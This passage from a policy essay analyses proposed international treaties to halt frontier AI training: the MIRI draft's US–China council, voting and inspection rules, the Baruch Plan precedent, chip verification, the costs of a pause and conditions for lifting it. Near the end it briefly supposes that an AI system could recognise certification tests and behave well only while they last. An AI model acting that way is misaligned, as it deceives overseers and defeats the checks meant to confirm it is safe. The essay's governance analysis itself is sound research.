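The first claim depends heavily on the second, because holding back is the better choice only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, stated the same condition two months before the essays appeared, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). Wagman thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

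Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. This objection is strongest against a low limit on the size of training runs, since inspectors could expose very large runs more easily. Harris also calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly, but only after an AI disaster with a large death toll.

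NIPP expects China to cheat whatever the treaty's terms, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did under nuclear agreements. Since China is behind in models and hardware, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up in secret. This is a serious reason to insist on inspections. But being behind also gives China a reason to want a treaty that holds, because without one it may lose the race. A country with far fewer chips would also find it harder to hide enough of them to overtake the leader.

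Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would test these arguments. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes their AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, with no verification or enforcement. Regroup Playbook's list of proposals at the UN General Assembly that September includes a Turkish call for a UN convention, a Singaporean call for a framework convention, and German and Singaporean support for mandatory testing and incident reporting, but no moratorium. A framework convention can still lead to binding limits. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did so two years later.

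## Who would control the treaty's institutions

A treaty that limits AI training has to specify who can change the limit and who decides whether a member has broken it. Seven powers matter most: setting limits, licensing training runs, keeping the chip register, sending inspectors to suspected sites, declaring a violation, authorising force, and ending the restrictions. Whoever held all seven would decide which AI systems anyone in the world could build.

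### The two-member council in the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft creates an Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the technical body's director-general. The technical body does the daily work, such as tracking chips and deciding which research to restrict.

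| Power | Who holds it | What the United States or China can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Technical body, under the council; director-general for up to 30 days | Veto a change |
| Licensing training runs above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Refuse any run |
| Holding the chip register | Technical body | See all of it |
| Sending inspectors to a suspected site | Council | Block the inspection |
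| Declaring a violation | Council | Block the finding |
| Authorising force | Nobody; any Party may act | Attack without the council's approval |
| Ending the restrictions | Council, by amending the agreement | Keep them in force, or withdraw with 12 months' notice |

The council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The director-general, who serves a four-year term that can be renewed once, can act alone only when delay would endanger security. He or she can then immediately change a training limit, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

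Under the draft, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing, and the draft does not limit their grounds for refusing. Sixteen H100s can do such a run in about a week, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as large ones. A Brazilian company training a modest model in São Paulo, for example, would need American and Chinese approval.

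Members outside the council have no vote. The council may invite them to its discussions, and they can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect once the United States and China agree on it. Only council members pay for the regular budget, so poorer countries don't have to. But if the United States and China split the budget equally, either could halve it by refusing to pay.

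Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects geopolitical reality and lets the agreement adapt faster, because few governments have to approve changes. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. No limit on AI training could work without both countries, but that does not explain why no other country should have a vote.

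### A suspected site in China

Suppose American intelligence agencies suspect that a building in Sichuan contains 5,000 undeclared H100s. The United States asks China for an explanation, finds it unconvincing and requests a challenge inspection. China could veto the request, because the draft appears to have no rule requiring council members to abstain from votes about their own territory. Even if China agreed to an inspection, it could reject individual inspectors, because the inspected government must approve the team.

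The director-general could not send inspectors either, since the emergency power covers only limits and definitions. The United States would have some leverage, because its inspectors could refuse every Chinese training run above 10²² FLOP until China opened the building, and it could hold up the budget. But China could retaliate in the same way, and the 5,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in a little over two days during the dispute.

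If the building were in Malaysia, the United States and China could agree to inspect it. Malaysia would have no vote on the decision and would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the requesting country nor the suspected one may vote. The MIRI council could not copy this rule while it had only two members, because nobody would be left to vote. It could instead let each member order a fixed number of inspections a year. The United States and Russia had such a right under the New START treaty, though only for declared nuclear sites.

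### Other voting rules

The next table applies several existing or proposed voting rules to the site in Sichuan.

| Model | Votes needed for an inspection |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Both members, including China |
| Companion treaty | Eight of 15, if all vote |
| IAEA board | 18 of 35, if all vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None, but 31 of 41 can stop it |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15, with no veto from China or the other four permanent members |
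| Votes weighted by computing power | The United States alone |

The companion treaty to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes its voting procedures from the IAEA. No member of its 15-seat council has a veto. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten go to countries that the other members elect. All members contribute funds on a scale based on the United Nations' own.

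The IAEA's board has used majority votes in disputed cases. In September 2005 it found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and the Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. In 2011 the board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council over the reactor that Israel had bombed, but Russia and China opposed the move and the Council took no action. A majority vote also doesn't guarantee that an inspection will happen. When the board demanded access to two North Korean sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

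Under Miotti's treaty, members would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where China and the United States already have vetoes. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, but they have claimed the right to veto the decision on whether a question is procedural. In a 1948 telegram published by the State Department, American officials planned how to avoid such a "double veto" by the Soviet Union in a debate on atomic energy.

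The Security Council would have trouble enforcing its decisions even if nobody vetoed them. Under the UN Charter, countries were supposed to sign agreements making armed forces available to the Council, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports that no country has concluded one. The same paper says that UN bodies are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and sometimes strongly oppose it. This is a serious drawback because companies own most of the chips and employ most of the experts.

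The International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes roughly by economic size. Important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States would have about 75 per cent and could win any simple majority alone. China would gain a veto only if decisions needed more than 85 per cent, and all other countries together would gain one only above 90 per cent. Countries could also increase their votes by buying the chips the treaty is supposed to control.

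Scher and colleagues would let the MIRI council grow, perhaps by adding countries with particular leverage over AI development. If every new member received a veto, the council would soon struggle to act. Suppose each member had an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a useful proposal. The members would all support it 81 per cent of the time on a council of two, 59 per cent on a council of five and 21 per cent on a council of 15.

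### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that no great power could veto. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had first recommended an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the committee did not think inspections and policing were good methods of control. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the committee's plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

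President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that nobody could veto them. He addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each following a further stage of international control, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first.

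The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto. A 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the plan would create "an international trust dominated by the United States" through a reliable majority of votes. The commission's vote showed why the Soviet Union might fear this. A New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says the commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

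ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. But the veto was probably not the only obstacle. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme, and the plan would have opened its territory to outsiders while the United States still had nuclear weapons. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted the plan if it had included a veto.

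Baruch may also have risked the plan for little gain. Time's *Atomic Age*, written during the negotiations, objected that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment. A majority vote to punish a great power has little effect unless other countries are willing to go to war.

The MIRI draft gives China a veto like the one the Soviet Union demanded. The companion treaty instead repeats Baruch's offer of majority voting without a veto. China might object to majority voting for the same reason the Soviet Union did, although the United States can no longer count on winning UN votes. In October 2022, for example, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating alleged abuses in Xinjiang.

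Time's objection is weaker against majority votes on inspections. If a council voted to inspect the building in Sichuan and China refused, other governments would see the refusal and could take it into account. A treaty could therefore allow vetoes over sanctions and force but not over inspections and findings of fact. The MIRI draft does almost the opposite, since either government can block an inspection but any Party can attack without the council's approval.

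The balance of power may matter more than the voting rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act now. A government that believed this would have little reason to give China an equal vote.

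A crisis could change its position, but perhaps not for long. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the nuclear negotiations of 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that "this support can be tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

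### A joint laboratory with exclusive rights

Baruch's authority would also have had the exclusive right to research atomic explosives, according to a paper from the Eisenhower Library republished by ICAAD. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a similar monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, with MAGIC as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block any other training run above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP.

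MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to design safer, more understandable ones that could do the same things. If they could prove the new models safe, they would slowly build more capable ones. If not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, possibly in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its scientists would agree to have their private lives monitored and not to work on similar projects after they left. They could go to prison for revealing secrets.

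Unlike a simple ban, a joint laboratory would let some frontier research continue without a race between companies. It would also give countries a reason to join, because members would share the laboratory's results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific advances, such as new medical treatments, made with specialised AI systems.

*Taking control* (2023) also argues for MAGIC, saying it would give the world "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules, and they want only a small group to have access to the most advanced research, even if many countries join. Most members would have to trust that group's account of what it was building. Neither paper supplies the rules that would determine whether the oversight was democratic.

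MAGIC's secrecy would also have technical drawbacks. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. Each extra site would be another place secrets could leak from. They also warn that methods developed to make small models safer could make the largest models much more powerful if anyone applied the methods to them.

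Scher and colleagues object to building advanced AI for now, even in an international laboratory. Such a laboratory could remove the pressure to hurry, but it could not guarantee that its researchers would learn to control what they built. The MIRI draft bans training new frontier models, so there would be no laboratory for a government to capture. The question of who would control one could return later, since Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project might be one condition for eventually lifting the restrictions.

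Another danger is that an agency could judge its own work. The agency planned in Miotti's treaty would enforce the moratorium, research powerful AI and decide when it had enough evidence to build human-level AI safely. Even if its scientists sincerely believed they were ready, an outside body should make that decision.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, as one tentative lesson from the Baruch Plan, that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The IAEA, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority Baruch proposed, is evidence for this view. But its record of partial success would not satisfy supporters of a moratorium.

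### Power over countries, companies and researchers

Many governments already complain that others make decisions about AI without them. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none, while only seven belonged to all. The MIRI council would be more exclusive than those initiatives.

Middle powers and developing countries have also objected. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that middle powers had to act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest datacenters). In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa, called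 for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with access and training for developing countries. China also signed that statement, so it would find a private arrangement with the United States awkward to defend.

The companion treaty would give these countries elected seats, but its permanent members would be the same five as the UN Security Council's, which is a long-standing grievance. The African Union has asked since 2005 for at least two permanent seats on the Council, with the same rights as existing members, and India has long sought a permanent seat. These demands suggest that the treaty would start with less support if it kept the same five, though they don't show that the African Union or India would reject a limit on AI training.

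Some countries could bargain for more control. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, so a chip ban would need both countries' cooperation. Nigeria or Indonesia would have much less leverage, even though the rules would bind them just as tightly. If countries joined the two-member council according to their leverage, it could become a group of rich countries. The United States is already gathering partners in Pax Silica, and China in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

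MTS Live's *America First* prefers a direct treaty between the United States and China, citing the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example of how badly multilateral bodies can work. But the WTO's experience is also evidence against a two-member council that decides by consensus, because one member, the United States, paralysed the WTO's appeals court by blocking the appointment of new judges. Under the MIRI draft, either government could similarly keep the post of director-general empty.

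**Companies.** Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be vulnerable to this. It would need experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate. It would keep a list of approved training methods, which would give companies whose methods were already on it an advantage over newcomers. An exemption from the training limit could be worth billions of dollars, and a company with influence in Washington or Beijing could ask its government to oppose an exemption for a competitor.

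Under the draft treaty, a researcher's own government could oversee interviews by foreign officials, to prevent misconduct. That could protect an American scientist from Chinese pressure, but it would not help a Chinese scientist who feared the Chinese government. The draft also covers researchers who have left AI if they previously worked on restricted subjects.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because a few people might control a superintelligence. They think a ban would give societies time to build better institutions first. They also point out that governments already conduct extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research.

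This is a strong reply to someone who expects controllable superintelligence soon. It is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible, because the surveillance would begin immediately and the greater danger might never arrive. The comparison with an unrestrained race also does not justify this particular council, because a treaty could stop the same training runs while giving other countries votes and researchers a right of appeal.

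### Limits on the controllers

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as protections against abuse, but their draft applies these unevenly.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that regulators should control particular decisions, not knowledge. Nuclear rules, for example, restrict enriching uranium but not studying its chemistry. The MIRI draft's limits on training and chips would meet this standard, but its ban on publishing and teaching some AI research would not. Without the research ban, however, better algorithms would steadily weaken the limits. Drafters could at least require the council to approve any expansion of the ban before it took effect, instead of letting the director-general expand it for 30 days.

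Publishing the technical body's decisions would make other abuses easier to notice. The body must share everything it learns with the United States and China, but it does not have to make its decisions public. The director-general may release detailed test results if doing so might reduce the risk of extinction. A better rule would require the body to publish every refusal, exemption and change of limit, along with its reasons, but leave out code and military secrets. The IAEA already publishes detailed reports while keeping industrial secrets confidential.

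A company that lost its chips or its permission to train would also need somewhere to appeal, and the MIRI draft provides no court for this. The UN Security Council had no court for appeals either when it froze the assets of people it suspected of supporting terrorism. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU regulation that applied such a freeze to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review these cases, and removed Kadi from its list in 2012. An AI tribunal could work similarly, although it would need judges who could examine secret evidence and decide within days.

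The director-general would also need protection from pressure by individual governments. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. Under the MIRI draft, no government could dismiss a director-general alone, but it could still withhold its share of the budget. A wider group of funders would therefore make the office more independent.

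Separating inspection from enforcement is harder, because the United States and China would be involved in both. The technical body would gather evidence, the council would judge it and individual governments would act, but these two countries would send inspectors, receive all the evidence, sit on the council and have most of the military power. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s also relied on staff lent by governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That December the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI inspectorate could also employ its own staff, though the United States and China would probably still insist on sending some of their own inspectors.

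Expiry dates would stop temporary powers from becoming permanent, but they can also undo necessary cuts to the training limit. If the director-general lowered the limit in an emergency, either government could restore the old one after 30 days by refusing to approve the change. A government could also loosen the restrictions over time by vetoing every reduction, because better algorithms would allow developers to train more capable models under the same limit.

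The agreement has no expiry date. If the council had to renew it after ten years to keep it in force, the United States and China would have to justify their powers again, but either could end the restrictions by refusing. If all the members voted on renewal instead, no single government could make that choice, and the other countries would have a say in how long the council kept its powers.

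## Bringing the restrictions into force, keeping them and lifting them

The MIRI draft describes a finished system, but none of its institutions exists yet. In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which governments might build it, starting with the United States and China. They offer this as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation. They say arms control agreements have usually developed in stages, and that governments could take the early steps before they were willing to stop anything.

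### From transparency to a halt

| Stage | Main steps | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | A joint declaration on responsible AI; a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; early tracking of chips | The United States and China, perhaps with others |
| 2. Regular communication | Secure channels between officials; yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and datacenters; notice of large training runs | The United States and China, with voluntary reports from others |
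| 3. Negotiation and trials | Talks on the limits; tests of methods for checking how chips are used | The same two, with safety commitments from others |
| 4. Halt | The full agreement takes effect | All members |
| 5. Research | Work on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects | All members |
| 6. Superintelligence | Governments put the solutions into practice | All members |

The first three stages would not stop any training runs or chip sales, and the appendix gives no duration for any stage. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after three years of talks a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Governments would then have to start with a lower limit or accept more capable models.

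Open preparations could also prompt governments to stockpile chips, which is a reason to count chips before negotiating limits on them. Under Appendix C, governments would begin tracking hardware in stage one, but they would declare only some of what they found.

A government can do much of the early work alone. It can protect whistleblowers, pay for research on verification, and make companies report their chips, their most capable models and any accidents. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips. These buyers could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead, which would leave inspectors with fewer sites to find. New chips could include a location check that their owners cannot switch off.

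Two governments can trade information that neither would disclose alone, such as the locations of datacenters. They can also test monitoring equipment on each other's chips before either depends on it. If the two were the United States and China, they could halt most frontier development for perhaps a couple of years before anyone else caught up. A longer halt would also have to include the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, and any other country with enough chips for a prohibited run.

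### Losses that would be hard to reverse

Barnett's paper examines which developments would take away governments' option to stop AI, and rates 15 of them by how easily governments could reverse them. It does not call for stopping AI now.

| Rating | Hardware | Methods and models | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of registered chips | None | States refuse inspection; AI companies gain influence; nobody enforces the rules |
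| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Developers can train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Society depends on AI; power spreads among more countries |
| Almost impossible | None | Algorithms improve; new approaches need far less computation; someone builds or releases a dangerous model | None |

If a monitoring method fails, inspectors can replace it or switch the chips off, but only if they know where the chips are. Barnett thinks governments with strong political support might still recover chips from hidden datacenters, but that a wide spread of chips among many owners could be effectively irreversible. New chips would be difficult to track if many more countries learned to make advanced ones, so he wants to keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later.

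These ratings are one researcher's judgement. The rating for existing chips may be too pessimistic if production stops, because lost chips would eventually wear out and nobody could replace them. Model weights do not wear out, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. People could also run a dangerous model on clusters too small to register.

This suggests that governments can improve monitoring equipment after an agreement begins, but need to know where the chips are before it begins and to act before anyone trains a model too dangerous to use.

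### The political position in December 2026

The United States and China have taken a few of the steps in stages one and two. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officials discussed a way to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but VOA (2026) reported shortly before the November summit that it was not yet operating.

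Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

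Trump told NBC that he and Xi Jinping both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two leaders did adopt a written declaration with Vladimir Putin on strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform.

The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it does not limit chips or training. It resembles the promises in stage one of Appendix C, but those would appear in a joint declaration. The incident channel is more relevant to a treaty because governments would need a quick way to ask about a suspicious datacenter, though the channel would not oblige a government to answer.

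Controls on chip sales have advanced further, but for a different purpose. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories need to keep their lead. A treaty would need China's consent, and controls that aim to keep China behind may make its consent harder to get.

Just before the summit, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with technology supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners, according to VOA, were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This could help enforce a ban on chip sales, especially as Singapore is a major importer of AI chips and South Korea makes much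 of their memory. But they also promised to protect private investment and growth, so they want to secure the supply of chips rather than reduce it. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have the most control over chip production, are not on the list. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

China proposed its own organisation, WAICO, in July 2025 to promote cooperation and wider access to AI, not to limit training. The White House accord is voluntary, so it cannot be enforced against American companies, let alone foreign ones. None of these arrangements authorises anyone to act against a datacenter.

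Some developers now sound more like the campaigners. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the MAIM plan, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Her proposal comes closest to the moratorium, but an American law could not bind Chinese companies. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out a treaty with foreign inspectors.

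The public seems more sympathetic. In the AP-NORC poll from early October, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But people who think that could still oppose a chip ban, Chinese inspectors in American datacenters or an airstrike.

### What a pause would cost

A halt to training does less economic damage if people can keep using the AI they already have. Chips used for training could serve customers instead, though a sudden surplus of computing power would probably lower what their owners could charge. Companies that had borrowed money expecting better models might still fail. *The Closing Window* predicts that a halt will become politically harder as businesses, armies and private users come to depend on AI, and as investors put more money into datacenters.

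The cost rises sharply if inspectors cannot check a site and have to close it. A company with 100,000 H100s, bought at $30,000 each and written off over five years, would lose $600 million of the chips' value for each year the site stayed closed, and its customers would lose the service.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates the loss to customers in one scenario. A laboratory spends 7.5 months using all its computing power for safety research, then resumes development while doing more safety research than before the pause. Customers lose about half the value of the services they would otherwise have received over two years, but only 4.1 per cent over five. Computing power keeps growing in the scenario, so the later years count for much more, and a politician facing an election in two years would see mostly the loss.

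Gan's estimate covers only AI services and excludes the wider consequences of delay. If Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, a pause would lead to deaths that the estimate leaves out. But the estimate also leaves out the chance that a catastrophe would end AI services.

### When waiting lowers the risk and when it raises it

Gan also calculates how a pause affects the chance of losing control of AI. His main assumptions, taken from the AI Futures Project, are that a laboratory working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, that it has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that time, and that the supply of computing power doubles every six months.

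The danger has two sources in the model. Running an AI system adds some danger every month, and more capable systems add more. Each advance in capability also adds danger, however long the advance takes. If H is the total of both, the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − e⁻ᴴ

A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. Now suppose that safety research achieves nothing. A pause of m months then changes H by:

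m × h − s

Here h is the monthly danger from the system in use during the pause, and s is the danger that the laboratory later avoids by catching up faster.

If the pause begins at the start of the 18 months, h is only 0.00235, so waiting 12 months adds 0.0282 to H. Computing power quadruples during the pause. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so the laboratory resumes at twice its former speed and finishes in about 11 months instead of 18. It spends less time running the most dangerous systems, which lowers H by 0.201. Overall, H falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to about 70 per cent.

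A later pause has a very different effect. In the next table, the first row and the break-even month are Gan's results, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Start of 12-month pause | Danger added while waiting | Danger saved afterwards | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

A late pause raises the risk because the laboratory spends a year running a system that is already dangerous. At month 15 the monthly danger is about 22 times its level at the start, but the benefit of pausing is only about a fifth larger. Slowing down can also raise the risk. If the laboratory cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its computing power throughout, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability,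 including the most dangerous ones.

Pauses look much better if safety research works. In Gan's main version, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. A year's pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. But Gan derived the 8.3 per cent from the AI Futures Project's guess that a cautious regime would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. The result is therefore a consequence of that guess, not separate evidence that pauses work.

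One drawback of making companies use every chip for inference during a pause is that customers get all the computing power, and safety knowledge in the model then grows at half its usual rate. A government could set aside some computing power for safety researchers and still keep the policy popular.

The model assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules, that no rival overtakes it during the pause, and that the danger ends once the laboratory reaches the final level. The 75 per cent figure is higher than AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent in the surveys Gan cites. If a halt to chip production stopped the growth in computing power, a useless early pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 per cent.

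### Unused computing power

Fast catch-up lowers the risk in Gan's model, but some other researchers fear it. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could allow very rapid progress when the agreement ends, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can backfire. Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast advances are more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to test one system before it helps to build the next, catching up could add more risk than it removes.

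The MIRI draft could leave a lot of unused capacity, because it lets factories keep supplying monitored datacenters. Once a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP ended, a developer with a million H100s could use about 10²⁸ FLOP in four months, ten thousand times the limit. Better algorithms would make the jump larger.

Besides capping chip production, governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit tenfold at a time and testing the new models before raising it again. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ would take four steps. A fixed end date would be riskier, because developers could have their chips, data and plans ready for that day. If the treaty collapsed suddenly, governments would have no time to raise the limit in steps.

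Collapse becomes more likely if the restrictions get harder to verify. *The Closing Window* suggests responding to improvements in distributed training by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though skilled cheats might disguise these transfers. Old models may also improve without new training. Scher and colleagues point out that a new prompting method could make a model much better at a critical task. Under Article XIII of their draft, the inspectorate would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to tighten those limits.

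If verification weakened anyway, Scher and colleagues write, national leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Suspicion alone could push them to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence, even if no secret project existed.

### Conditions for lifting the restrictions

The proposals differ on what should end a halt and who should make the decision.

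| Proposal | When development could resume | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | When researchers have shown over years that they can control AI, and other safeguards are in place | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Miotti's treaty | When there is enough evidence that human-level AI can be built safely | The agency that does the research |
| Hardwired pause | After about ten years, possibly longer | The participating governments |
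| Amodei's capability rule | Whenever a model's safeguards match its abilities | A qualified agency |

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the final wording open. They want alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, to be a strong field with years of success. Experts would have to agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and perhaps a single, globally monitored project to build it. National leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power and the risk of war.

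Those extra conditions could make a temporary halt permanent, since governments have been trying to solve some of these problems for centuries. A fixed period avoids this and is easy to verify, but ten years could pass without any progress on safety. Conditions based on evidence are better in principle, but all the evidence would come from systems less capable than superintelligence, and methods that control those systems may fail on a superintelligent one.

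Gan nevertheless finds little benefit in letting AI advance further before stopping so that safety researchers have better systems to study. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, waiting for the best moment lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points more than pausing at once. If early knowledge remains fully useful, there is no gain from waiting.

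Whoever certifies a method of control will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one in five proposed methods works, and a test passes 95 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the others. About 30 per cent of the methods that pass would not work. A second, equally accurate and independent test would cut this to about 4 per cent. However, both tests might pass the same faulty method if an AI system could recognise them and behave well only while they lasted.

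The obvious candidates to certify that the restrictions can be lifted all have an interest in the decision. Developers would profit if the restrictions ended, while an inspectorate would lose its purpose. The United States and China would each consider who stood to gain, and either could block a change. A panel of scientists who worked for none of them could at least publish the evidence before the governments voted. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels similarly assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the member states decide what to do.

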